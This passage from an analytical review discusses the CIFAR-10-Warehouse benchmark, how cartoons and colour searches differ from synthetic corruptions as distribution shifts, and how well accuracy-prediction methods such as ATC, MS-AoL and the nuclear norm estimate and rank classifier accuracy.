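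Sun and colleagues plotted the features of bird images on a two-dimensional map. The red and yellow birds each spread more widely than CIFAR-10's birds, but the two colours partly overlapped. Images from different search engines covered noticeably different areas. This suggests that changing the engine adds more variety than changing the colour, although a two-dimensional map of one class can distort distances. Two engines may also return the same photograph. Recht and colleagues removed near-duplicates when they built CIFAR-10.1, whereas Sun and colleagues mention only removing noisy images.

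The grouping also affects what the published MAE figures mean. To predict accuracy on Google's yellow cartoons, Sun and colleagues fit a line to the other 179 sets, which include eleven more Google cartoon sets and 36 cartoon sets from other engines. The test therefore measures error on a new colour from a familiar source. Eleven of 179 points have little influence on a single straight line, so the other Google sets probably improve the prediction only slightly. The 47 other cartoon sets together could improve it more. A stricter test would leave out a whole source, or all the cartoons, and fit the line to the rest.

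Sun and colleagues say their coverage of domains is broad but not exhaustive, and they intend to publish further versions. They add that most sets, with 2,000 to 5,000 images, are too small to be good training sets, though this hardly matters for accuracy prediction.

They also concede that ten classes are few compared with DomainNet's, but they defend starting with CIFAR-10 by arguing that a method that fails on ten classes is unlikely to work on many. That is plausible but not certain. In Garg and colleagues' tests, ATC's error was lower on natural shifts of ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes, than on new photographs for CIFAR-10. The networks and shifts also differed, but the result shows that more classes do not always make accuracy harder to predict.

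## How cartoons and unusual colours differ from noise and blur

Corruptions such as noise and blur damage the pixels to a chosen degree but leave the objects, composition and class frequencies unchanged. For example, a blurred photograph of a horse still shows the same horse in the same field.

A cartoon horse can be sharp and still look very different from a photograph of a horse. Flat colour replaces the texture of the coat, a drawn line marks the outline, and the head may be half as large as the body. These changes matter because image classifiers rely heavily on texture. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people, by contrast, recognise scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs. Cartoons also can't be graded by strength the way noise and blur can, because they aren't made by altering a photograph.

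Searching for images by colour, unlike tinting existing ones, also changes which objects appear, and that alone can lower accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of living horses and 60% of toy horses right, whatever their colour. Its accuracy is 88.5% on a brown set with 95% living horses and 5% toys, but 69% on a blue set with 30% living horses and 70% toys. Accuracy falls by almost 20 points even though colour has no effect on any prediction.

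### Robustness to corruptions and to new photographs

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) checked whether classifiers that cope well with corruptions also cope well with natural shifts, as they would if both tested the same ability. They used 204 ImageNet classifiers and 213 test conditions, including 38 corruptions and seven natural shifts such as ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and video frames.

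Comparing accuracies on the shifted images alone would be misleading, because a better classifier usually does better everywhere. Suppose one classifier falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but it has lost far more. Taori and colleagues therefore measure what they call effective robustness:

effective robustness = target accuracy − β(source accuracy)

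Here β is the target accuracy expected from source accuracy alone. It comes from a line fitted to ordinary classifiers, using the accuracy-on-the-line pattern. If the line predicts 68% for the first classifier and 80% for the second, their effective robustness is +7 and −4 points, respectively.

Among classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a linear correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average of all corruptions, but training on brightness changes or blur did not make classifiers substantially more robust to newly collected datasets.

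Training on much larger and more varied data helped most on natural shifts, but the gains were small. In the best case, the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs and is a mild shift, so the correlation of 0.24 is not evidence about cartoons.

### Paintings, toys and shopfronts

Hendrycks and colleagues used four new datasets to dispute an early version of this conclusion. One of them, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami and toys. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs, so renditions should be rare in ImageNet's training data.

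The table shows error rates for ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained in various ways, and for a larger network of the same type. AugMix combines simple changes to the training images, such as shifting them or reducing the number of tones. DeepAugment changes the images by passing them through a second network with deliberately distorted weights.

| Network and training | Error on photographs | Error on renditions |
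|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| With speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| With AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| With about ten times as much labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8% | 58.7% |

Training on noisy images hardly reduced the error on renditions, but training on more varied alterations reduced it by up to 10.7 points. The largest reduction came from combining DeepAugment and AugMix, which also set a record on ImageNet-C, so the gain on corruptions carried over to a natural change of style. Taori and colleagues confirm this in the final version of their paper, where the combination has an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. The best ResNet-50 in the table still gets more than half the renditions wrong.

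Self-attention, a component that helps a network relate distant parts of an image, improved results on ImageNet-C but made almost no difference on renditions. The same was true of pretraining on about ten times as much labelled data.

A third dataset contains Google Street View pictures of shopfronts, with one condition changed at a time. The classifier was trained on pictures taken in North America in 2019 with a new camera system. Its error was 27.2% under the same conditions, 28.6% with an older camera and 56.7% in France, where buildings and shopfronts look different. AugMix lowered the error in France by only 1.3 points, and the other alterations raised it.

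Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. Their experiments suggest that artificial blur is a good substitute for real blur and a partial guide to changes of texture and style, but a poor guide to changes in what the pictures show. They call their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is too strong given the results for shopfronts.

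### When a gain carries over

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offer an explanation for the conflict between the two studies. They propose that a classifier copes with a new corruption if some of its training images were altered in a similar way, even if different programs produced the corruption and the training alterations. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something close to motion blur.

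To measure similarity, they describe each alteration *t* by its average effect on a network's features:

*f*(*t*) = average over images *x* of [ features of *t*(*x*) − features of *x* ]

The distance from a training method to a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average *f* to the nearest alteration that the method produces:

distance = minₐ ‖*f*(*a*) − average *f*(*c*)‖

where *a* runs over a large sample of the training alterations and *c* over random versions of the corruption. The formula uses the nearest alteration instead of the average one because a few similar training images are often enough. In one test, a network still did well on impulse noise when only a small fraction of its altered training images contained that noise.

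Mintun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 512 combinations of nine basic image alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between the network's error and the distance from the training alterations to the corruption was above 0.6. They then wrote 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, while keeping the set about as difficult on average as ImageNet-C for a network with ordinary training. One of the methods they tested, Patch Gaussian, adds noise to square patches of the training images.

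| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Gain over ordinary training, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8, then 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9, then 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1, then 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix were almost equal on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian lost nearly all its advantage on the new corruptions. The new corruptions were not simply harder, because several networks that did not rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent decline. Robustness to one group of corruptions may therefore not carry over even to other corruptions.

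Mintun and colleagues did not test natural shifts, so their explanation of the earlier conflict is only a hypothesis, though it fits the results for blurry photographs and French shopfronts. Deng and Zheng tested their regression on transformations missing from the sample sets. The explanation suggests a stricter version of this test, in which a developer holds back the types of alteration that look least like the rest. Passing it would still not guarantee good estimates on cartoons.

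### Classifiers trained on web images

Many current networks also learn from images that resemble the older corruptions, because their training data comes from large web collections such as LAION, which contain blurry, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests how well such networks perform on unfamiliar images. A high score may only mean that the training data contained similar damage.

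The replacement for ImageNet-C uses six artificial distortions, each at five strengths. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The other four use shifted strips, bent vertical lines, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. The Fréchet distance from LAION was about 70 for the new images and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Across nine web-trained networks, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on the new set and averaged about 10 points on other common test sets.

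One large network classified 99.8% of the undistorted images correctly, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the images with stickers. Fine-tuning on the same distortions raised these figures to 80.6% and 67.4%, so the distorted images still contained much of the information needed to classify them. The comparison of Fréchet distances is stronger evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar than low accuracy, which does not prove it alone because Li, Klein and colleagues chose the highest strengths so that people or a standard network would do no better than guessing.

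Cartoons may be familiar to web-trained networks too. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that CLIP networks trained without renditions did much worse on them than networks trained on equally large sets of images that included them. An estimated 8% to 14% of the images in one LAION subset are renditions. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures cut a network's error on renditions from 57.5% to 24.2%. Instagram contains many artistic images, so the improvement does not show that the network learned to handle an unfamiliar style.

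The accuracy-prediction tests on CIFAR-10-Warehouse use classifiers trained only on CIFAR-10. These classifiers were trained on far fewer images than a web-trained network, so heavy blur and cartoons are both still useful tests for them. For a classifier fine-tuned from a web-trained model, a developer would need to know whether the pretraining data included heavily blurred images or cartoons before treating either as a new kind of image.

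### What corruptions do well

Corruptions are still widely used, and *Suppress and Diversify* (August 2026) describes robustness to them as a major research focus. They are an easy way to make labelled test sets, and because nothing else about the images changes, any fall in accuracy must come from the corruption.

Using the same photographs also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of 10,000 photographs right before blurring and 88% afterwards. If 300 predictions change from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right, the standard error of the fall in accuracy is 0.20 percentage points. It would be 0.44 points if the sharp and blurred images came from two separate samples of 10,000. Testing graded strengths of damage can also show whether accuracy falls steadily or drops sharply beyond some level.

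Synthetic tests can also rank models well when the natural shift resembles the corruption. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Their average performance across the common corruptions correlated very strongly with their performance on ACDC, a collection of real driving scenes in adverse conditions such as snow, fog and darkness. The paper concludes that there is no need to collect such images in the wild. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same analysis, so it is not independent support.

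The evidence doesn't support that conclusion for shifts such as cartoons, because artificial fog and snow imitate conditions in the real test set, just as artificial blur imitated the blurry photographs.

### Training on one kind of image and testing on 180 sets

Sun and colleagues also used CIFAR-10-Warehouse to study domain generalisation, which aims to train classifiers that work on domains they have not seen. Their results show how much harder cartoons are than other natural shifts when the training data contain none. They trained a ResNet-18 network on up to four new collections:

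- 4,000 generated photographs
- 4,000 generated cartoons
- 4,857 photographs from Yandex, a search engine that supplied none of the 180 test sets
- 4,044 cartoons from Yandex

They kept a quarter of each collection for validation. The table gives average accuracies, in per cent, for ordinary training without a domain-generalisation method. The first column uses only the generated photographs, the second uses every collection except the Yandex cartoons, and the third uses all four.

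| Test sets | One source | Three sources | Four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generated photographs | 95.4 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Generated images with unusual prompts | 79.8 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| Generated cartoons | 77.0 | 93.9 | 95.9 |
| Pexels photographs | 90.9 | 96.0 | 96.3 |
| Google, keywords only | 77.9 | 88.2 | 89.3 |
| Google, cartoons | 48.7 | 70.6 | 83.9 |
| Baidu, keywords only | 69.7 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
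| Baidu, cartoons | 39.8 | 55.9 | 67.5 |
| All 180 sets | 72.3 | 83.5 | 87.9 |

With one source, accuracy on searched cartoons ranged from 39.8% on Baidu to 48.7% on Google. Adding "cartoon" to the search lowered accuracy by 29 to 37 points within each of the four engines that supplied sets both with and without it. These comparisons keep the engine and the range of colours the same, so they isolate style better than comparing cartoons with Pexels photographs would.

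Accuracy on ordinary photographs also depended on their source, and was 21 points lower on Baidu's keyword sets than on Pexels. Averages over "natural" sets can therefore hide large differences in difficulty, even when none of the sets consists of cartoons.

Adding the Yandex cartoons as a fourth source raised average accuracy from 62.4% to 75.7% on the 48 searched cartoon sets, but only from 90.4% to 91.6% on the 95 keyword sets. The extra images thus helped mainly with their own style. Searched cartoons make up about a quarter of the collection but account for more than half of the total rise from 72.3% to 87.9%. Training data also grew about fourfold, so not all of that rise comes from greater variety.

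Special training methods made much less difference. With four sources, the best of them, spectral decoupling, averaged 89.0%, 1.2 points above ordinary training. With one source, its lead was 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs.

The single source probably gave the generated test sets an advantage, because its images also came from a diffusion model. The 95.4% on plain generated photographs therefore probably overstates how well the network handles a new source. But generated images also seem inherently easy to classify. When Sun and colleagues trained only on Yandex cartoons, at least three of their five training methods still gave 90% to 91% accuracy on plain generated photographs, compared with 79% to 83% on Google's keyword sets.

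Cartoons are also difficult when the source images are photographs rather than generated images. With Yandex photographs as the only source, at least three methods scored 94% to 95% on Pexels but only 54% to 58% on Google's cartoons. The experiment did not include corrupted images, so it cannot show whether the networks that did best on cartoons would also have done best on noise or blur.

### Whether the tables isolate colour

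The main tables for CIFAR-10-Warehouse average over all the colours from each source, so they show differences between sources, such as Google and Bing, but not between colours. The map of red and yellow birds gives no accuracies.

A researcher could make a better comparison with this collection by averaging the accuracy for each colour over Baidu, 360, Sogou, Google and Bing, so that no single engine's style dominates the result. The first three engines offer the same 12 colour options, and those of Google and Bing differ by only one or two. The averages would show which colour searches are hardest, but they would not separate the effect of colour from that of the images' content.

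Recolouring existing images could separate the effect of colour from the effects of different objects, backgrounds and image sources. Suppose that making CIFAR-10 images mainly purple lowers a classifier's accuracy by 5 points, while its accuracy on purple search results is 20 points lower than on CIFAR-10. Colour alone would then probably explain only a small part of the 20-point drop, and the other differences would explain most of it. Recolouring would be a corruption, but a useful one here because it changes only the colour.

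### Distance from the training images

Sun and colleagues also measured the Fréchet distance from CIFAR-10 to every test set and compared it with accuracy. Accuracy tended to fall as distance grew in both collections, but the rank correlation was stronger on the 188 corrupted sets (ρ = −0.93) than on the Warehouse (ρ = −0.81).

They also report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of sets that are in the same order by distance and by accuracy, minus the share in opposite orders. It was −0.77 on the corrupted sets and −0.62 on the Warehouse. If there are no ties, the more distant set was more accurate in about 12% of corrupted pairs and 19% of Warehouse pairs.

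The strength settings probably explain much of the difference. Increasing blur from the first level to the fifth moves an image's features away from the originals and removes detail that a classifier needs, so distance and accuracy change together. Natural sets have no single setting that changes both. A stock photograph of a ship against an orange sky may be far from the average CIFAR-10 image yet easy to recognise, as the Caltech photographs were in Deng and Zheng's experiment. A cartoon at the same distance may be much harder to recognise.

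The correlation may be weaker on the Warehouse partly because its sets are smaller, so chance has more effect on both the measured distance and the accuracy. But the Warehouse also covers a wider range of distances, with more sets above 10, which normally makes a correlation stronger. Since its correlation was still weaker, a given distance is probably a less reliable sign of low accuracy on natural images than on corrupted ones.

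## How the predictors score on 180 image collections

Sun and colleagues tested eight accuracy predictors on CIFAR-10-Warehouse and compared the results with those on 188 corrupted sets. They evaluated 73 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and their main results are averages across 40 of them.

Each comparison has ten entries from eight methods. One method counts the images with confidence above a fixed threshold, and it appears three times, with thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The others are entropy, ATC, DoC, the nuclear norm, the Fréchet distance, Bag-of-Prototypes and MS-AoL, the version of agreement-on-the-line for many target sets.

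### A line fitted to 179 labelled sets

For each network, Sun and colleagues compute a method's score *s* and the true accuracy *a* on all 180 sets. They then predict the accuracy on each set *j* in three steps:

1. Fit a straight line, *a* ≈ *b*₀ + *b*₁*s*, to the other 179 sets.
2. Insert the score of set *j* to get its predicted accuracy, *b*₀ + *b*₁*s*ⱼ.
3. Record the absolute difference between this prediction and the true accuracy *a*ⱼ.

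The MAE is the average of the 180 differences. For the corrupted sets, they presumably fit each line to the other 187.

This procedure, called leave-one-out evaluation, uses the labels of every set except the one under test. Developers rarely have labels for those other sets. Each prediction relies on 179 sets, which together contain about 605,000 labelled images. Fitting a line requires estimating only two numbers, so far fewer sets would probably work almost as well, but they would still need labels and have to resemble the target set.

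The best method in the benchmark has an average error of 4.45 points on the Warehouse. Labelling 50 random images from the target set would give about the same average error for a classifier that is 80% accurate. The published errors show how closely each score follows accuracy across related sets, not how well a developer could predict accuracy without any target labels. The fitted line removes any consistent error in the percentages from ATC and DoC, a correction that a developer without labels could not make. The test is more realistic for an organisation that already has labelled data from dozens of sites and keeps adding new ones.

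Repeated runs of a method on the same network and sets produce identical results, so Sun and colleagues give no error bars. But a different choice of sets would produce different averages, and because the sets come in related groups, differences of a tenth of a point between methods mean little. The benchmark also lacks a simple baseline, such as always predicting the mean accuracy of the other 179 sets. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the variation in accuracy a method explains if its error is 6 points.

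A developer can avoid new labels by fitting the line to corrupted source images. *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation* (2024), in which Peng and colleagues proposed meta-distribution energy, tests this on four natural collections. They used three CIFAR-10 networks and obtained these mean absolute errors, in points:

| Score | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | CINIC-10 | STL-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
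| ATC | 4.87 | 5.90 | 5.91 | 15.92 | 8.15 |
| Fréchet distance | 5.55 | 6.70 | 9.81 | 11.80 | 8.47 |
| Nuclear norm | 1.53 | 2.66 | 2.95 | 6.54 | 3.42 |
| Meta-distribution energy | 0.86 | 1.01 | 0.48 | 4.78 | 1.78 |

The nuclear norm and meta-distribution energy gave useful estimates on the first three collections, and every method did worst on STL-10, another collection of photographs. Peng and colleagues were testing their own method. Their errors are not comparable with those in the Warehouse benchmark because the networks and target sets differ. For instance, ATC's error on CIFAR-10.1 was 4.87 points in their tests but 1.2 in the tests by Baek and colleagues.

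None of the four collections consists of cartoons. A direct test would be to fit each line to the 188 corrupted sets and use it to predict accuracy on the 180 Warehouse sets. Sun and colleagues had the data to do this, but their published errors come from lines fitted to sets from the same collection they were tested on.

### Errors on the corrupted sets and on the Warehouse

The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points, averaged over 40 networks. It omits entropy and the two lower confidence thresholds, whose results were close to those of ATC and DoC.

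| Method | 188 corrupted sets | 180 Warehouse sets | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-AoL | 3.32 | 4.45 | 1.13 |
| Nuclear norm | 3.58 | 5.48 | 1.90 |
| Confidence above 0.9 | 3.59 | 6.42 | 2.83 |
| Bag-of-Prototypes | 3.63 | 6.15 | 2.52 |
| ATC | 3.74 | 6.64 | 2.90 |
| DoC | 3.81 | 6.75 | 2.94 |
| Fréchet distance | 6.04 | 7.35 | 1.31 |

Every method did worse on the Warehouse. The average error over all ten entries rose from 3.96 to 6.40 points, even though each line was fitted to sets from the same collection.

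The smaller size of the Warehouse sets explains little of this, since chance changes the accuracy on an average-sized set by only about half a percentage point. A wider range of true accuracies could explain more. When accuracies vary more, a score that captures the same share of the variation leaves larger errors in percentage points.

On the corrupted sets, all the methods except the Fréchet distance are within 0.8 points of each other. MS-AoL leads ATC by only 0.42 points there, compared with 2.19 points on the Warehouse. A researcher who tested only on corruptions could reasonably have concluded that MS-AoL was not worth the computation needed to run seventy networks.

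### Photographs, cartoons and generated images

The overall increase hides large differences between the three main parts of the Warehouse:

| Method | Keyword searches (95 sets) | Cartoon searches (48 sets) | Generated images (37 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-AoL | 2.72 | 5.78 | 7.17 |
| Nuclear norm | 4.82 | 7.15 | 5.00 |
| Confidence above 0.9 | 4.34 | 9.53 | 7.70 |
| Bag-of-Prototypes | 5.24 | 6.78 | 7.68 |
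| ATC | 4.57 | 9.88 | 7.74 |
| DoC | 4.63 | 10.10 | 7.86 |
| Fréchet distance | 6.24 | 9.48 | 7.43 |

On the keyword sets, most methods did only slightly worse than on corrupted images, and MS-AoL did better (2.72 points against 3.32). So accuracy is not always harder to predict on natural images than on corrupted ones. All the keyword sets come from colour searches, so the results also suggest that unusual colours add little difficulty for most methods. But the published figures are averages over colours, so a few difficult colours could go unnoticed.

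Searched cartoons were much harder, with ATC's error more than twice its error on the keyword sets. Adding the word "cartoon" to a search raised ATC's error by 3.5 points on Bing and by 5.5 to 6.8 points on Google, Baidu and 360. MS-AoL's error rose by 1.7 to 3.8 points. These comparisons hold the engine and the range of colours constant, so they are good evidence that the change of style matters. Yu and colleagues later reached a similar general conclusion on other datasets, that current predictors work on some shifts, such as corruptions, but not on all natural ones.

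Part of the difference may arise because the fitted line fits the largest group best. Suppose 95 keyword sets and 48 cartoon sets all have the same score, but the classifier gets 80% of the images right in the keyword sets and 65% in the cartoon sets. The line would then predict about 75% for every set, which is 5 points too low for the keyword sets and 10 points too high for the cartoon sets. The error is larger for the cartoon sets partly because there are only about half as many of them.

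A developer working with cartoons for the first time might get larger errors than the published ones. In the same example, a line fitted only to the keyword sets would predict 80% accuracy on the cartoons, an error of 15 points.

### Where the best methods fail

MS-AoL has the lowest overall error, but it did poorly on some of the generated sets. The nuclear norm had its own weak spots, as a finer breakdown shows:

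| Method | Generated photographs | Generated cartoons | Generated, unusual prompts | Google keywords | Bing keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-AoL | 4.99 | 8.35 | 8.09 | 2.23 | 2.96 |
| Nuclear norm | 7.60 | 3.15 | 4.32 | 2.99 | 10.86 |
| ATC | 6.81 | 7.21 | 9.10 | 3.40 | 5.02 |
| Bag-of-Prototypes | 12.67 | 4.57 | 5.94 | 3.25 | 10.87 |
| Fréchet distance | 12.55 | 3.83 | 6.04 | 3.98 | 12.98 |

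On generated cartoons, MS-AoL had the highest error of all ten entries. For the ResNet44 network, its error was 11.66 points, compared with 3.33 for the nuclear norm and 2.81 for Bag-of-Prototypes. On objects in unusual settings or materials, such as caged ships and Lego deer, MS-AoL had slightly lower error than ATC but almost twice that of the nuclear norm.

One possible reason is that networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs make the same mistakes on such images. If most of them label an origami bird "aeroplane", they agree but are wrong. This would make MS-AoL's estimates too high, but the published errors are absolute, so the direction cannot be checked from them. The explanation is also incomplete, because MS-AoL was the best method on searched cartoons, where networks could share mistakes just as easily.

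The Fréchet distance and Bag-of-Prototypes failed on plain generated photographs, with errors above 12 points. Like the Caltech photographs in Deng and Zheng's tests, these pictures are probably easy to classify even though their features differ from those of the source images.

The nuclear norm, Bag-of-Prototypes and the Fréchet distance also did badly on Bing's keyword sets, with errors of 11 to 13 points, but did well on Google's. ATC and MS-AoL did not do badly on Bing's sets. The cause is unclear, but uneven class frequencies could affect all three of the scores that did badly, because each depends on the make-up of the whole set. Running the predictors on the nearly balanced version of the Warehouse that Sun and colleagues built would help test this explanation.

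Including the twelve Bing sets reverses the ranking of the nuclear norm and ATC. Over all 95 keyword sets, the nuclear norm had a slightly higher error than ATC (4.82 points against 4.57), but without the Bing sets its error would have been lower (3.95 against 4.51). An average over "natural photographs" can therefore depend on which search engines supplied them.

### Whether the Warehouse reorders the methods

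Sun and colleagues argue that conclusions drawn from the Warehouse could differ from those based on existing test sets. As evidence, they rank the ten entries by error on the corrupted sets and again on the Warehouse, and compare the two orders with Kendall's τ. Ten entries form 45 pairs, and the published errors give the number that changed places:

| Network or average | Kendall's τ | Pairs that changed places |
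|---|---|---|
| ResNet44 | 0.066 | 21 |
| RepVGG-A0 | 0.733 | 6 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.644 | 8 |
| Average errors of 40 networks | 0.96 | 1 |
| Average errors of 70 networks | 0.69 | 7 |

The correlation for ResNet44 looks dramatic almost entirely because it counts much the same change many times. Six of the ten entries are closely related confidence scores: the three fixed thresholds, entropy, ATC and DoC. On the corrupted sets, their errors for ResNet44 were 3.06 to 3.46 points, about the same as or slightly lower than those of the nuclear norm, Bag-of-Prototypes and MS-AoL (3.41 to 3.92). On the Warehouse, the confidence scores had errors of 6.80 to 7.96 points, while the other three had errors of 4.56 to 5.65. Of the 21 pairs that changed places, 20 consist of a confidence score and a method of another kind.

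That change still matters when choosing a method for ResNet44. Counting images with confidence above 0.9 worked best on corrupted sets, but its error on the Warehouse was 2.2 points higher than MS-AoL's.

Averaging over networks removes most of the changes in ranking between the corrupted sets and the Warehouse. With 40 networks, only Bag-of-Prototypes and confidence above 0.9 swap places, and MS-AoL and the nuclear norm are the two best methods in both tests. With 70 networks, Bag-of-Prototypes falls from second place on the corrupted sets to seventh on the Warehouse. Its Warehouse error is almost the same as with 40 networks (6.20 points against 6.15), but the extra networks lower ATC's error from 6.64 to 5.99, below that of Bag-of-Prototypes. The evidence for a general reordering is therefore weak, and the main difference is that methods nearly tied on the corrupted sets are further apart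 on the Warehouse.

Sun and colleagues also say that the Warehouse identifies the better methods more consistently. MS-AoL was best on the Warehouse for ResNet44, RepVGG-A0 and ShuffleNetV2, while on the corrupted sets confidence above 0.9 was best for ResNet44 and Bag-of-Prototypes was best for the other two. But for VGG13, a fourth network in their appendix, the Fréchet distance had the lowest error on both the corrupted sets (2.48 points) and the Warehouse (4.09), although it has the highest error of all the methods in the 40-network averages.

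The choice of network has a large effect on prediction error, especially for confidence-based methods. Each network gets its own fitted line, so differences in error between networks must come from how widely the sets scatter around each line. Averaged over the prediction methods, errors for individual networks ranged from about 2 to 12 points on the Warehouse and from about 2 to 6 on the corrupted sets. The nuclear norm, the Fréchet distance, Bag-of-Prototypes and MS-AoL varied between networks by similar amounts in both tests, while the confidence scores varied much more on the Warehouse. A developer who trusts ATC because it worked on another network therefore takes a greater risk with natural images than tests on corrupted images suggest.

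Rankings also differ within the Warehouse. Sun and colleagues report that the lowest correlation between groups is 0.305, between the unusual prompts and the plain generated photographs, but this figure may be too high. In the 40-network averages, these two groups rank 30 of the 45 pairs of methods in opposite orders, giving a τ of −0.33. The published errors for ResNet44, RepVGG-A0 and ShuffleNetV2 also give negative values. A method's success on one of these groups is therefore at best a poor guide to its success on the other.

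### Missing classes and small target sets

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of missing classes by removing one or two classes at a time from the Warehouse. Removing cats, dogs, frogs or ships left the confidence-based methods about as accurate as before, and removing deer and horses, which are easily confused, made them more accurate. The nuclear norm was sensitive to missing classes.

This result agrees with the formula for the nuclear norm and with the tests by Deng and colleagues on unbalanced versions of ImageNet, so the weakness is likely to appear on other datasets. It could be worse in practice, because the experiment removed the same classes from every set, and a newly fitted line could absorb some of the effect. If only the target set lacked a class, the line would not be adjusted for it.

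Sun and colleagues also reduced the target sets step by step to 100 images. Every method's predictions became less accurate, more so on the Warehouse than on the corrupted sets. Some loss is unavoidable, because chance alone can move the classifier's accuracy on 100 images by several points, and a score computed from so few images is less stable. This result applies to any dataset, and it supports the complaint by Kivimäki and colleagues that tests on thousands of images provide little evidence about how methods perform on small batches.

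Set size may also affect comparisons between the Warehouse's fourteen groups. Groups with fewer images tended to have higher prediction errors, with a Kendall's τ of −0.406 for the 40-network averages. Sun and colleagues call this relationship weak, but with only fourteen groups, chance would produce one at least this strong about one time in twenty. Size is not the main cause of the errors on cartoons, however, because Bing's cartoon sets have the fewest images of any group but a lower average error than the cartoons from Google, Baidu or 360.

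### Other training data, larger images and retrained models

Sun and colleagues repeated the test with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10-F, a collection of Flickr images with the same classes as CIFAR-10. Most methods predicted accuracy on the Warehouse better for these classifiers than for those trained on CIFAR-10, probably because Flickr photographs resemble the Warehouse's web images more closely than CIFAR-10 images do. The prediction errors were still much higher than those for CIFAR-10 classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

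Sun and colleagues conclude that accuracy is harder to predict when the training data differ more from the test data. The results on cartoons support this, but the evidence from the new training set is limited because it compares only two training collections, and because the nuclear norm, the Fréchet distance and Bag-of-Prototypes followed a different pattern, which they don't explain. The errors on plain generated photographs and Bing's keyword sets show that difficulty also depends on the method.

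In the experiment with 224×224 images, which also used different training data, scores computed from the softmax outputs, such as ATC and the nuclear norm, tended to do better than the Fréchet distance and Bag-of-Prototypes. In the main test at 32×32, Bag-of-Prototypes had a lower average error than ATC, so the ranking of methods on small images may not hold for larger ones. The results at 224×224 also varied between the four classifiers. For VGG13, many scores tracked accuracy less closely on the Bing and 360 sets.

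Finally, Sun and colleagues checked whether the predictors still work on a classifier trained with a domain-generalisation method, spectral decoupling. They applied the Fréchet distance and the nuclear norm to a ResNet-18 trained this way and to one trained ordinarily. Each score worked about equally well on both versions. This is a weak test, because spectral decoupling hardly changed the classifier's accuracy. A method that altered the network's confidence or features more strongly could still make the predictors less reliable.

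## How well the predictors rank models across 29 datasets

CIFAR-10-Warehouse mainly tests whether a score tracks one network's accuracy across target sets. ODP-Bench, which Yu and colleagues published in October 2025, tests whether a score ranks many networks correctly on a single target set. It contains 1,444 trained models, 29 datasets and ten predictors: ATC, DoC, the nuclear norm, neighbourhood invariance, MaNo, the dispersion score, meta-distribution energy, agreement-on-the-line, COT and COTT. It excludes methods that need extra training, such as rotation prediction.

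For each dataset and predictor, Yu and colleagues calculate ρ between the predictor's scores and the networks' true accuracies. They call a predictor effective on a dataset if ρ is above 0.7. The main results don't report prediction errors in percentage points.

The pool of networks depends on the dataset:

- For ImageNet and most of its variants, it consists of 109 ready-made networks from Torchvision, a public software library.
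- For CIFAR-10, it has 57 networks: 19 architectures, each trained from three random starts.
- For PACS, similar collections and the subpopulation datasets, each choice of training data has 30 networks. Half are ResNet-50s and half are ViT-B/16s, a type of transformer. Each architecture starts from three kinds of pretraining, with five runs of each.

### Why earlier correlations were close to 1

Many earlier papers reported correlations above 0.95, but they calculated them separately for each architecture. In *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation*, for example, the average ρ on corrupted Tiny-ImageNet was 0.988 for ATC and 0.992 for the nuclear norm. On the same kind of images, ODP-Bench reports correlations of 0.617 for ATC and 0.553 for the nuclear norm.

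The earlier figures come from an easier task, comparing one network's accuracy across datasets. Suppose a network gets 90%, 75% and 50% of images right at three strengths of blur, and its mean confidence is always 10 points above its accuracy. Confidence still ranks the three sets correctly. Now suppose three networks get 70%, 71% and 72% right on one blurred set. Their mean confidences are 82%, 79% and 75%, which are 12, 8 and 3 points too high, so confidence ranks the networks in reverse order.

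Yu and colleagues argue that their test is more useful, as well as harder, because a realistic pool of models contains different architectures. That is true for choosing a network, but not for tracking one deployed network across many target sets.

### Corruptions compared with other shifts

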